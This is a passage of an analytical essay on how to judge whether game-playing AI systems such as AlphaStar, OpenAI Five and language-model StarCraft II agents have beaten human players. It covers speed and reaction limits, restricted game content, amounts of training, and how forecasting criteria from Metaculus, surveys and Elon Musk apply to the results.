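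The five-second limit still allows shorter bursts. A program could make one action per game step and use all 22 in just under a second, a rate of more than 1,300 APM, then wait about four seconds. A one-second limit would prevent this. The five-second limit should also apply to every possible five-second period. If it applied only to consecutive blocks, a program could make 22 actions at the end of one block and 22 more at the start of the next. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar also had limits over longer windows to keep its average rate reasonable.

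A criterion also has to define what counts as an action. AlphaStar could choose any group of its units and give them an order in a single action, while a human usually has to select the units first, which makes at least two actions. If the game counts these separately, 22 of AlphaStar's actions in five seconds could appear as 44, or 528 APM. Duplicate actions did not count toward the limit. Both details may help explain why the game sometimes measured AlphaStar's APM at above 500 on the ladder. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that converting between AlphaStar's actions and the game's APM is difficult. Korzekwa looked at ladder replays that he believed, but did not know, were AlphaStar's. In those replays, the peaks reached no more than 380 APM and did not occur in combat.

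Korzekwa suggests basing the speed limit on the lowest speed at which a human can still succeed at the highest level. In his replays, one professional won without exceeding 215 APM in combat, though Korzekwa may have missed a higher peak in that game. If a program won under a limit of 215, its speed could hardly explain the victory. A limit of 450 would only keep the program from exceeding the speed that the fastest human might reach, and the program could sustain that speed with perfect accuracy in every battle.

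Vinyals and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the limit during training, using a simplified setup with one map and only Protoss players. The ratings come from games against other programs.

| Limit during training | Actions in five seconds | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the ladder limit | 2.2 | 1,145 |
| 25 percent | 5.5 | 1,419 |
| 50 percent | 11 | 1,536 |
| Ladder limit | 22 | 1,540 |
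| 200 percent | 44 | 1,411 |
| No limit | Unlimited | 1,392 |

Halving the limit made almost no difference, which suggests that AlphaStar did not need all 22 actions to play well against other programs. Raising the limit made the program weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster programs may have spent more of their training perfecting unit control and less learning different strategies. This fits what TLO saw, but does not show that extra speed is useless against people. The training was much shorter than AlphaStar's full run, and a human may find fast attacks harder to answer than another program does.

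*At Human Speed* (2018) treats reaction time and actions per minute (APM) as separate human limitations. Professionals rarely exceed 400 APM even in StarCraft, according to the paper, while a program that acts on every second frame of a game running at 60 frames per second makes 1,800. Delaying all of the program's responses by a quarter of a second would not reduce its APM, and a program limited to one action per second might still respond to an attack almost instantly.

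AlphaStar's delay had two parts. On the ladder, about 110 milliseconds passed between when the program received an observation and when the game carried out the program's response. The program also decided in advance when to observe the game next. It waited 370 milliseconds on average, and sometimes several seconds, so it could be late to notice something unexpected.

The average reaction time depends on how much these waits vary. If T is the length of a wait and an event happens at a random moment, the average reaction time in milliseconds is

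110 + E[T²] / (2E[T]),

where E stands for the average. If every wait lasted exactly 370 milliseconds, the event would come on average halfway through one, and the program would react after 110 + 185 = 295 milliseconds. If half the waits lasted 100 milliseconds and half lasted 640, the average wait would still be 370, but the average reaction time would be about 390. Events are more likely to fall within the long waits because these take up more of the game.

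AlphaStar may have reacted more slowly on average than a person in a laboratory test, who takes about 250 milliseconds. But it could react in little more than 110 milliseconds when it had chosen a short wait, and it may have chosen shorter waits during battles. A rule setting a minimum delay, unlike one limiting the average, would prevent such fast reactions.

OpenAI Five observed Dota 2 on every fourth frame, and the game carried out its response four frames later. An event could wait between one and four frames for the next observation, so the total delay was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds. Berner and colleagues compare this with a human reaction time of 250 milliseconds, which they think is probably too low for someone playing Dota 2, so OpenAI Five probably reacted faster than its opponents on average. It could also choose the exact frame on which an action took effect,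 which let it time a spell to within 33 milliseconds. At 7.5 observations per second, it could make up to 450 actions per minute with each hero. OpenAI chose this pace partly to make the program react more like a human and partly to save computing power.

**Pointing accuracy.** People trade speed for accuracy when they aim a mouse. The psychologist Paul Fitts found in 1954 that the time needed to reach a target is roughly

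a + b log₂(2D/W),

where D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b depend on the person and the device. Halving the width of the target or doubling its distance adds the same amount of time. A program that sends coordinates directly to the game has no such cost. It can give orders at opposite ends of the screen in consecutive steps, 45 milliseconds apart, and it never clicks on the wrong soldier by accident.

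On the ladder, AlphaStar chose locations from a grid of 256 by 256 points covering the whole map. Vinyals estimated that it was accurate to about half the width of a medium-sized unit. According to Vinyals and colleagues, it was less accurate than a human inside the camera view but more accurate outside it, where a human has to click on the small overview map. AlphaStar could also select any of its units anywhere on the map, while a human has to use control groups or move the camera. Vinyals and colleagues say that it did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had learned from human games and was penalized in training for departing from human play.

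TLO found the ladder version's control "excellent and precise" but thought a human could in theory match it. He also told Rock Paper Shotgun that the program handled some units worse than people do and sometimes blew up its own troops. Even so, its accuracy was much less limited than that of a player using a mouse. The grid made every click slightly imprecise, but it did not make difficult clicks slower or less reliable than easy ones.

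### The Sejong matches

Speed alone was not enough for programs to beat professionals before AlphaStar. The clearest evidence is Song Byung-gu's 4–0 win over four bots at Sejong University in 2017. He beat MJ bot from Sejong, ZZZKBot from Australia, TSCMOO from Norway and Facebook's CherryPi in a total of 27 minutes. The longest game lasted about ten and a half minutes and the shortest four and a half.

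The BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game* reports that the Norwegian bot made 19,000 actions per minute (APM), while top players make up to 600. Slashdot's *Humans Are Still Better Than AI at StarCraft* quotes MIT Technology Review as giving this as the bot's speed "at one point", so it was probably a peak. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a bot can pad its count too. At the original StarCraft's 24 frames per second, a bot that repeated the same order to 13 units on every frame would reach 18,720 APM without making any new decisions.

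Even so, the bots could control their units much faster than Song could, but they still lost. In *AI still has long way to go*, he told Lee Min-hyung of the Korea Times that they made poor decisions in combat and played in rigid, stereotyped ways. According to the BBC, he also thought they were too cautious, although he called some of their reactions "stunning". Kim Kyung-joong, the professor whose team built MJ bot, said it followed a script and could not make decisions in real time. It had lost most of its practice games against 20 people before the event. Hexus had reported in 2016 that Kim thought AI was 100 times faster than humans at controlling units but far behind in planning.

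The best bots of 2018 were also much weaker than professionals. After running a contest between bots that year, Dave Churchill told MIT Technology Review that they could beat some amateurs but were far from expert level. "We aren't even close," he said in the magazine's article *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*.

These results are weak evidence of how much speed helps a program that already plays well. AlphaStar made much better decisions than the Sejong bots, so it may have gained more from 500 APM in combat than they did from 19,000. Song said that professionals might lose within three or four years if large technology companies assigned more people to the problem. AlphaStar beat MaNa less than fourteen months later.

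### Whether to limit speed at all

Professionals disagreed about speed limits before any program could challenge them. In 2017, MIT Technology Review asked two Korean players what rules they would want for a match against an advanced AI. Lee Jaedong, who had recently retired, agreed with experts who wanted to cap the machine's actions per minute (APM) at a high human level. He thought a program could beat a professional because it never tires and moves much faster. Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 StarCraft II world champion, thought any limit would make a match between the best human and the best AI less meaningful. He planned to win by playing unconventionally and stopping the program from scouting his bases.

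Byun's position matches how people treat other machines. Nobody slowed down Deep Blue's calculations before it played Garry Kasparov. If the question is whether any program can beat the champion at StarCraft II as Blizzard sells it, a program's speed is part of its ability, and a cap on speed would exclude some programs that might win. Byun also did not expect AI to beat a professional in his lifetime, so he saw little danger in leaving the machine unrestricted.

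But Deep Blue still had to take turns, so its speed only let it consider more moves. In StarCraft II, a faster program can also make more moves. A unit that is balanced when humans control it may be far too strong when a program can save each one from dying at the last moment, and the best strategy may then be to build little else. Scientific American explains that DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed to make sure it was out-thinking its opponents and not just out-clicking them. That is a good reason for a cap if the match is meant to show better judgment.

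Some experienced players reject this distinction between thinking and clicking. They argue that professionals have fast enough hands, as MaNa showed when he switched between control groups at 615 APM, but slow down in battle because they need time to decide what to do. Years of practice make those decisions almost automatic, which is much of what separates a professional from an amateur. By this argument, AlphaStar's speed in combat was a form of skill, and it would have fought much the same way with a mouse and keyboard. A grandmaster playing speed chess against a computer also loses because the computer finds better moves in the time available, not because it moves the pieces faster.

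Fast play does require fast decisions, but MaNa's 615 actions per minute (APM) is poor evidence that he could have physically matched AlphaStar. Switching between two familiar keys raises APM without requiring any aim, but combat orders often require precise clicks on small, moving targets. Even a professional who knows which soldier to save may click on the one beside it. Korzekwa found that the fastest human bursts generally did not involve such precise clicks.

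Researchers could test the argument by making AlphaStar use a simulated hand, with a cursor that takes time to move and sometimes misses. If it still won its battles as easily, its opponents were not losing because of their clicking. Even then, people could disagree about whether the victory was interesting, because deciding within milliseconds which of 30 soldiers to pull back is a skill, but a different one from planning. A match tests planning best when the program is limited to as many accurate actions as its opponent can make.

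## Whether the whole game was played, and how the skill was acquired

A program can stay within every limit on sight and speed and still play only a small part of the game its opponent has spent years learning. In December 2018, AlphaStar could play only one pairing of races on one map. OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions in a version with about a seventh of the game's heroes. Both programs had also accumulated more playing time in training than any human could in a lifetime.

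### What the matches left out

| Contest | Available content | Missing content |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Protoss against Protoss on the map Catalyst | Five of the six race pairings; all other maps |
| AlphaStar on the ladder, 2019 | All three races, four maps | Three of the seven ladder maps |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | The same five heroes for both teams | The draft, wards and Roshan |
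| OpenAI Five, August 2018 | 18 heroes | All other heroes; summoned units and illusions |
| OpenAI Five against OG, April 2019 | 17 heroes | 100 heroes; four items that give a player extra units |

The December agents could only play as Protoss and had trained only against Protoss. The first restriction matters little, because professionals also specialize in one race. DeepMind chose a single race to shorten training and make its internal results less variable. On the ladder, AlphaStar played as every race against every race, which is more than any champion has to do. A criterion modeled on human tournaments would let the program choose its race but require it to face all three.

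AlphaStar played on only four of the ladder's seven maps. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks before the test, and Vinyals and colleagues used the four maps that remained instead of retraining the program. This gave AlphaStar little advantage on the ladder, because human players can also reject up to three of the seven maps. DeepMind's (2019) statement that AlphaStar played "using the same maps and conditions as human players" is therefore nearly right.

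OpenAI lifted its restrictions in stages. The early games allowed no wards, which are items that reveal part of the map, and no Roshan, a monster that rewards the team that kills it. OpenAI (2018) called both "central components of professional-level play". OpenAI added them before the August matches and let the teams choose their heroes. The match against OG still left out 100 of the game's 117 heroes, according to Berner and colleagues.

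Berner and colleagues also wrote fixed rules that set the order in which the program's heroes bought items and learned abilities, and that controlled the courier, a unit that delivers items. The rules did not restrict OG, but they meant that engineers made some of the choices a professional makes during a game. AlphaStar's network, by contrast, chose what to build. A criterion for whether a program learned to play the whole game should state whether such rules are allowed.

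### Why a smaller pool changes the strategy

With n heroes available, the number of possible line-ups is

C(n, 10) × C(10, 5),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first factor counts the ways to choose ten heroes and the second the ways to divide them into two teams. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 line-ups. With 40 there are about 214 billion, and with 117 about 22 quadrillion.

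We cannot conclude from these numbers alone that the smaller game needs a different strategy, since many line-ups play alike. But removing an option changes how good the remaining ones are. In the simplified rush game, the attacker rushes one time in six and wins 55 percent of games, while the defender builds defenses half the time. If the rules ban rushing, the defender has no reason to build defenses, and the attacker's chance of winning falls to 50 percent. If the rules ban defenses instead, the attacker should rush every time and wins 80 percent of games.

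A Dota 2 hero that is mediocre in the full game may be excellent when the heroes that usually beat it are missing. In *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot aims to beat world*, a 2018 discussion, a strong amateur argued that the restrictions then in force removed much of the game's long-term planning, such as choosing heroes and items to suit the enemy team.

A small pool of heroes also makes the draft easier for a computer. OpenAI Five chose its heroes with minimax, which searches backward from the possible final line-ups. This is no longer practical with 40 heroes, according to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which presents a program by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent for the team arena game Honor of Kings. Teams drafted with their method won 86 percent of matches against teams chosen at random, and 68 percent against teams chosen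 by taking the heroes with the highest win rates.

OpenAI tried to enlarge the program's pool of heroes before the match with OG. OpenAI (2019) reported that going from 5 heroes to 18 had barely slowed the training. After several weeks of training with up to 25, however, the program played the new heroes only at about the 95th percentile of Dota players. It was still improving with them, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small, that its practice games were poorly matched, or that the program needed more time to catch up on the new heroes.

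### Tencent's larger version

Tencent's researchers trained their program on 40 of the 101 heroes that Honor of Kings had in October 2020. They avoided starting with random line-ups from the whole pool:

1. They divided the heroes into four groups of ten. For each group they trained a network on games between the same two teams of five, chosen so that each team won about half the time.
2. They trained a single larger network to imitate the choices of these four networks.
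3. They continued training this network with random line-ups from all 40 heroes.

The process took 336 hours. A program that practiced with random line-ups from the start was still 400 Elo points below the target level after 480 hours, which would give it an expected score of about 9 percent against a player at that level.

From February to April 2020 the program played weekly matches against professional teams and won 40 of 42. The researchers encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. In May the program played 642,047 public matches against players of roughly the highest rank and won 97.7 percent. Both sides chose from the same 40 heroes, and the rules were otherwise normal. The program averaged 80.5 actions per minute, compared with 80.3 for top players, and responded in 193 milliseconds.

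This result is better evidence than OpenAI Five's two games against OG that a program can consistently beat professionals with a fairly large hero pool. Playing 42 matches over ten weeks also gave the professionals some opportunity to learn. But the paper describes the opponents only as current professional teams, so it claims less than a victory over the champions. The program's pool also left out 61 heroes, and success at Honor of Kings does not show that the program would have succeeded at Dota 2, which has different heroes and items.

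### What happens when the game changes

Dota 2 received an update about every two weeks in 2018, according to OpenAI. An update may change a hero's strength, an item's price or the map's layout, so what a network learned before the update may no longer be correct. OpenAI began training on the game version used against OG only eight days before the match.

Berner and colleagues kept up with these changes using a method they called surgery. If an update added information that the program needed, they enlarged the network so that it initially made the same choices, then continued training it on the new version of the game. They did this more than twenty times in ten months, and estimate that restarting training each time would have taken 40 months.

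Because of surgery, the network that beat OG was much weaker than the same methods could have produced with a stable game. After the match, OpenAI trained a new network from scratch on the final version of the game. Within two months, and with about a fifth of the computing, the new network was winning more than 98 percent of its games against OpenAI Five.

Both laboratories also avoided some changes to the games. OpenAI dropped the hero Lich from its pool after an update altered his abilities, and DeepMind left out the new ladder maps. Human professionals have to learn these changes to keep winning, though they can often tell from a description what a change will do.

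A victory applies to one version of the game. OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor in April 2019, so its results don't show how it would have played later versions. A criterion should specify the version and how long it must have been available before the match. A match just after a large update would test how quickly each side adapts, while a program would have time to train on a version that had not changed for a year.

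### How AlphaStar's league worked

Vinyals and colleagues first trained the ladder version of AlphaStar to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent, then trained it further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. Before practicing against any opponent, the networks reached an average ladder rating of 3,699, higher than 84 percent of players.

They then trained in a league of 12 learning networks. Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat every opponent. Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six league exploiters trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league. Fixed copies of each network were regularly added to the league, which had almost 900 players by the end. The exploiters were often reset to the version that had only been trained to imitate humans, so that they would find new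 weaknesses instead of refining old attacks.

A main agent played at least 35 percent of its games against current main agents and half against earlier players. The rest were mostly against old opponents that it could no longer beat. When it played earlier players, the league chose each opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and p is a positive number that controls how strongly the league favors difficult ones. Suppose p is 2 and the agent beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. It would meet them in about 1, 28 and 71 percent of its games. Choosing all three equally often would let it raise its average score by improving against the easy opponents while still losing to the hard one.

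The agent received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and the learning method made actions that led to better results more likely. In some games the agent also received a reward for following a human player's choice of buildings and units, which kept it practicing a wide range of human strategies.

The human games were essential to this method. In a shorter experiment, a program that used the data in all these ways reached a rating of 1,540. One trained without human data reached only 149, below the 418 of the easiest computer opponent that comes with StarCraft II. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, improved the league by giving exploiters specific goals and teaching agents to adjust to each opponent.

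### How OpenAI Five practiced

OpenAI Five started with random choices. It played 80 percent of its games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions. At first the heroes wandered around the map. After several hours they began to collect resources and fight over the middle lane, and after several days they used basic human strategies.

Each hero's reward combined its own results with those of its team:

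reward = (1 − t) × own reward + t × team average.

OpenAI raised t from 0 to 1 during training, so the heroes first learned basic skills while their rewards depended on their own play, and later learned to make sacrifices for the team.

An early version of OpenAI's one-on-one bot, trained by playing against itself, beat other bots in March 2017 but played poorly against humans. OpenAI then randomly varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the bot began to beat people. OpenAI Five trained with the same variations. It did not train on human games, but OpenAI's staff used their experience of Dota to decide which intermediate results to reward.

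### How much practice the programs had

By April 2019, OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, at an average of 250 years per day of training. The total depends on whether each of the five heroes on a team is counted separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) counted them separately, multiplying an earlier rate of 180 years per day by five to get 900 years per day.

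Reliable figures for human professionals are hard to find. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*, an unofficial copy of a 2018 report in The Verge, OpenAI's Greg Brockman used a figure of 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a professional, or 1.4 to 2.3 years of uninterrupted play. OpenAI Five's 45,000 years are about 20,000 to 33,000 times as much.

The December version of AlphaStar had less practice. Each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft II, or about 1.75 million hours, in 14 days. If Brockman's figure also holds for StarCraft, that is between 90 and 150 times what a professional needs. The agents had also learned from recorded human games and played against opponents that had discovered other strategies during their own training.

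Each agent in the ladder version of AlphaStar trained on roughly 2,200 years of play, an estimate based on figures from Vinyals and colleagues, who do not give a total in years. Each agent's training system processed about 50,000 decisions per second for 44 days, and on the ladder AlphaStar waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. The system used all its data twice, so the estimate falls to about 1,100 years if we count each game once.

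### Whether a milestone should limit practice

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). One milestone in the survey was a program that could beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. They suggested that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol 50,000 in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to one.

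Survey respondents gave a median estimate of 17.6 years for AI to beat the best Go players with far less practice than AlphaGo had when it beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. Their median estimate for beating the best StarCraft II players, with no limit on practice, was six years. The respondents evidently saw learning from few games as a much harder problem than winning, although only 42 of them answered the Go question and 24 the StarCraft question.

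One argument for limiting practice is that a program with unlimited practice may win without being good at learning. If two players reach the same strength, one after 20,000 hours and the other after 394 million (about 45,000 years), we should expect the first to recover sooner when the rules change. Most problems outside games also lack a simulator that can run thousands of copies at once, so a program learning to manage a factory, for example, could not get 45,000 years of practice. OpenAI conceded that its methods needed "massive amounts of experience", which could be impractical outside a game or simulation, and called reducing this amount a next challenge for research.

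The reply is that a contest measures how well someone plays, and nobody disqualifies a chess champion for having studied more than the challenger. Someone who wants to use a program also cares about what it can do, not how long it took to learn. The owner of a trained program can copy it at little cost, while every new human professional has to start from the beginning. OpenAI also points out that simulated practice can transfer to the real world, since it trained a robotic hand entirely in simulation and then had it turn a physical block.

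Equal practice is also difficult to define. A professional's 20,000 hours do not include a childhood spent learning how objects move and what other people want, or what they learn from coaches and other players. AlphaStar had none of that background but learned from 971,000 recorded games. At ten minutes each, these would take a person about 18 years to watch nonstop. The Go milestone limits the number of games a program may train on but leaves open whether it may read every book about Go or learn other games first. For another milestone, playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice after less than ten minutes, Grace and colleagues explicitly allowed training on other games.

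Practice limits therefore belong in a criterion about learning, but not in one about whether machines can beat the best humans. OpenAI Five's victory over OG still counts despite its 45,000 years of practice, but needing that much practice weakens the inference that a program could soon reach the same level at a task that has no fast simulator.

### Language models that play StarCraft II

Elon Musk claimed that Grok 5 would learn games from their instructions, which is a very different way of acquiring skill. Researchers have tested something similar by having general-purpose language models, which are trained mainly on text, play StarCraft II. Most of these studies test the models against the game's built-in computer opponents. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists ten difficulty levels for these opponents, including Harder (level 5), Very Hard (level 6) and Elite (level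 7). Opponents at levels 8 to 10 cheat, for example by seeing more of the map or receiving extra resources.

The usual method gives the model a text summary of its resources, buildings and visible enemies, and the model chooses a command such as building a worker or attacking. Ordinary software then places the buildings and moves the units. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using this kind of interface, won 75 percent of its games at level 6 when its instructions included expert advice. It also won some games at level 7.

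*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) gave models control over the game's low-level actions, which leaves less work to other software. After additional training on StarCraft II, a small model with about seven billion parameters won 71 percent of games at level 6 and 73 percent at level 7. In *Orak* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro won all four of their matches against a computer opponent, while the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B won none.

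*Orak* paused the game while the models chose their actions. *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) did the same and describes this as typical of language-model agents for StarCraft II. Pausing removes much of what makes the game real-time. Without the pause, a model that takes ten seconds to choose an action would miss 224 steps of the game, during which an army could lose a battle. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026) attributes part of the delay to the amount of information in a StarCraft II game, which can exceed what a model can process at once. *AutoPILOT* (2026) names delay as a major reason why models that play from images fail at real-time games.

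Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-Star*, kept the game running and divided the work between two models. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, set goals about once a minute, such as saving for a new base or holding back an attack. A faster model, JEV, chose the next command from a list, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds. Both models received structured data instead of a picture.

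Playing Protoss against Zerg on one map, this system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7. It lost its only game at level 8, where the opponent could see more of the map. JEV without the planner failed to win even at level 2 and never built a second base. Between these tests, Ma and colleagues also improved the interface, so planning may not explain the whole difference.

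The system was much worse at fighting. It won only seven of 105 small battles, even though the game did wait for its decisions in those. In the four full games, it chose to wait 68 percent of the time and gave about 17 commands per minute, while a professional performs more than 300 actions per minute. But each command could set a goal for the whole army, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

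These results are far from professional level. DeepMind put the Elite opponent at around the level of a human gold-league player, well below Master and Grandmaster. After learning only to imitate people, AlphaStar's Protoss network beat it in 96 percent of games and had a ladder rating of 3,607. By Blizzard's formula, a player with that rating would win fewer than one game in 10,000 against a professional rated 6,000. The small model won 73 percent of its games at level 7, a lower rate than AlphaStar's before it had practiced against anyone. Ma and colleagues' two wins at that level are too few to show whether their system is any better, since a system that won only a quarter of its games would win two in a row about 6 percent of the time.

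The comparison is rough, because the studies used different game versions, races and maps. It is also a poor guide to how quickly the models will improve. GPT-3.5 was already an old model when it beat level 6, and Ma and colleagues went from failing at level 2 to winning at level 7 by adding only a planner and a better interface. But all of these win rates come from games against other programs, and a professional would quickly notice an opponent that reconsiders its plan only once a minute.

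## How written criteria have judged the same events

Forecasters, survey designers and Elon Musk have all written criteria for when a program has beaten human players. The verdict on the same AlphaStar games depends on which criteria are used, mainly because they differ in which opponents the program must beat and what it is allowed to see.

### Five wordings

In Metaculus' *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, 258 forecasters made predictions about StarCraft II. Metaculus gave the answer as January 24, 2019, the day DeepMind presented AlphaStar. Whether a win is "impressive" depends largely on the judge. AlphaStar's 5–0 score against MaNa was impressive because no program had done anything like it, but a critic could reply that the program fought faster than any human can.

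Metaculus opened its question about the ten best StarCraft II players on November 17, 2019, and 154 people made forecasts. The question closed on November 30, 2023, and twelve days later Metaculus recorded that the event had not happened. A place in the top ten is easier to check than impressiveness, but a judge still has to decide whether to rank players by tournament results or ladder ratings, and whether winning a single game is enough.

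That last choice makes a large difference, because a rule that counts single games could credit a program with defeating a player who would usually beat it. By Blizzard's formula, the final Protoss version of AlphaStar would have won about 10 percent of its games against a professional rated 7,000, and would have had a 65 percent chance of winning at least one of ten such games. Scientific American reported that the final version frequently met professionals on the ladder, so a chance win over a top player was quite possible.

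The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a different test. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the program had to beat the best human players "at least 50% of the time, given a video of the screen". Respondents estimated when this would be feasible, defined as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. They were instructed to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to.

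The survey item mentions StarCraft II's continuous play, hidden enemies and need to prepare surprise attacks, but it sets no speed limit and does not specify the races, maps or number of games. It also does not explicitly forbid giving the program other data along with the video, although Korzekwa reads it as video only, which is the natural reading.

The survey's standard, "at least 50% of the time," refers to a program's chance of winning, which a match can only estimate. A program that wins 45 percent of its games falls short of that standard but would still win a best-of-five match 41 percent of the time. A judge who accepted one such match win as meeting the standard would often be wrong about a program close to the threshold.

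Korzekwa used stricter wording in his own survey of friends, colleagues and other onlookers in early 2019. He asked how long it would be until "we see (in public)" a program that works from screen pixels alone, plays and reacts at "human-level" speed, and is "very clearly better than the best humans". "Human-level" and "very clearly" would still need to be defined with numbers. He wanted to describe a result that would convince almost anybody that AI was better at the game, and not for "boring" reasons such as speed. He later wrote that he had not worded his forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the answers.

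On November 25, 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5 try to beat the best human League of Legends team in 2026. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the program would watch a monitor through a camera, with no data feed from the game, and would react and click no faster than a human.

The table compares the five wordings. For Metaculus' questions, it covers only their titles, dates and outcomes.

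| | Metaculus, "impressive defeat" | Metaculus, top ten | Survey of 2016 | Korzekwa, 2019 | Musk, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | A professional | One of the ten best players | The best players | The best humans | The best human team |
| Required result | An "impressive defeat" | A defeat | Winning at least half the time | Being "very clearly better" | Beating the team |
| Input | Not in the title | Not in the title | Video of the screen | Screen pixels only | A camera pointed at a monitor |
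| Speed | Not in the title | Not in the title | No limit | Human-level APM and reactions | Human-level reactions and clicks |
| Publicity | Not in the title | Not in the title | No match needed | In public | Not specified |
| Date | Answer: January 24, 2019 | Not by November 30, 2023 | When the task becomes feasible | When people see it in public | During 2026 |
| Judge | Metaculus | Metaculus | None named | None named | None named |

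### The verdicts on AlphaStar

The next table applies each wording to AlphaStar's results. Where the answer is no, the cell lists the conditions the result failed to meet. Musk's conditions are adapted to StarCraft II, with the best human player in place of the best team. The column for the 2016 survey shows whether the games demonstrated the task, since the task could have been feasible without being demonstrated.

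| Result | "Impressive defeat" of a professional | Defeat of a top-ten player | Survey of 2016 | Korzekwa's wording | Musk's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLO, 5–0 | Doubtful | No: opponent | No: opponent, input | No: opponent, input, speed | No: opponent, input, speed |
| MaNa, 5–0 | Yes | No: opponent | No: opponent, input | No: opponent, input, speed | No: opponent, input, speed |
| MaNa, 0–1 | No: AlphaStar lost | No: AlphaStar lost | No: AlphaStar lost | No: AlphaStar lost | No: AlphaStar lost |
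| Ladder, 61 wins in 90 games | Probably | No such win reported | No: input, result | No: input, result | No: opponent, input |
| Serral, 4–1, from a forum post | Yes, if the score is right | Yes, if the score is right, but before the question opened | No: input | No: input, too few games | No: input |

TLO's games are doubtful even under the loosest wording because he was a professional but wasn't playing the race he competed with. They count only if "professional" is read as describing the person rather than the level of play. MaNa's games don't have this problem, and Metaculus' answer of January 24 fits them well because the public learned of both matches that day.

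The same games against MaNa do not meet the top-ten criterion because he seemingly finished 13th in the 2018 world championship circuit, according to AI Impacts (2020). A judge could decide otherwise only by ranking him against other Protoss players, as DeepMind did.

Any criterion that assumes an arranged match is hard to apply to ladder results. AlphaStar won most of its games against strong opponents, which many people would find impressive. But its final ratings were lower than TLO's, so it would probably not have won half its games against the best players.

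The games against Serral seem to contradict Metaculus' finding that no AI had beaten a top-ten player by November 2023. The games may have been too early to count. The forum post with the score is dated November 4, 2019, thirteen days before Metaculus opened its question, and a question about when something will happen normally counts only later events. Metaculus could therefore have answered it without deciding whether the score was right. A judge could also have rejected the games because the evidence was second-hand, or because five games on a convention computer were not a proper match.

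None of the results meets the criteria set by the 2016 survey, Korzekwa or Musk, because AlphaStar never played from the screen. If the condition on input were dropped, only the games against Serral could meet the survey's criterion, since he was probably one of the best players and AlphaStar reportedly won more than half of them. They would still not meet Korzekwa's, because a player only as strong as Serral would do at least as well as AlphaStar did in 19 percent of five-game matches. They might meet Musk's if the program's speed was acceptable and the judge counted Serral, the previous year's champion, as the best human.

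Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in their 2022 report on a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, state that AlphaStar used video input, but DeepMind's own descriptions say that every version received lists of units instead of a picture. A reader who relied on the mistaken statement could conclude that AlphaStar had met the survey's condition on input. Korzekwa wrote in September 2019 that the 2016 prediction had not yet resolved, because it specified a program that receives only video.

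### The date of a victory

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had given a 50 percent chance that a program would beat a professional by the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat TLO on December 12 and MaNa on December 19, but DeepMind kept both matches secret until January 24, 2019. On New Year's Day, anyone outside the small group who knew about the matches would have concluded that the forecast event had not happened in time, and would have had to reverse that judgment after the announcement.

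One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Brundage's score is 0.25 either way, because his forecast was exactly in the middle. Someone who had given a 90 percent chance would score 0.01 if the judge used the date of the match and 0.81 if the judge used the date of the announcement. Two forecasters could therefore change places in a ranking because a laboratory waited five weeks to publish a video.

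The match date is correct for measuring what programs could do in 2018, because DeepMind's later announcement did not change AlphaStar's strength. People who need to act on the answer, for instance to settle a bet, can only use what is public, so the announcement date suits them better. A rule can combine the two by counting matches played before the deadline if the laboratory publishes them within a fixed period afterward. With a period of 60 days, both December matches would have counted for 2018.

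Korzekwa's condition that "we see" the program "in public" also leaves some doubt about the date. DeepMind broadcast recordings of the December games on January 24 and released the replays, but the public could not watch the games live. The victory dates to the broadcast if recordings are enough, but does not count at all if the condition requires a live match.

Secrecy also makes a published score weaker evidence, because a laboratory may play several matches and announce only the one it wins. A program exactly as strong as its opponent would win a five-game match 5–0 about one time in 32. If a laboratory secretly played ten such matches, it would have a 27 percent chance of at least one 5–0 win. Nothing suggests that DeepMind did this, but readers of its announcement had to trust the company. A laboratory can remove the doubt by registering a match with an outsider beforehand, even if both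 keep it secret until the result is ready.

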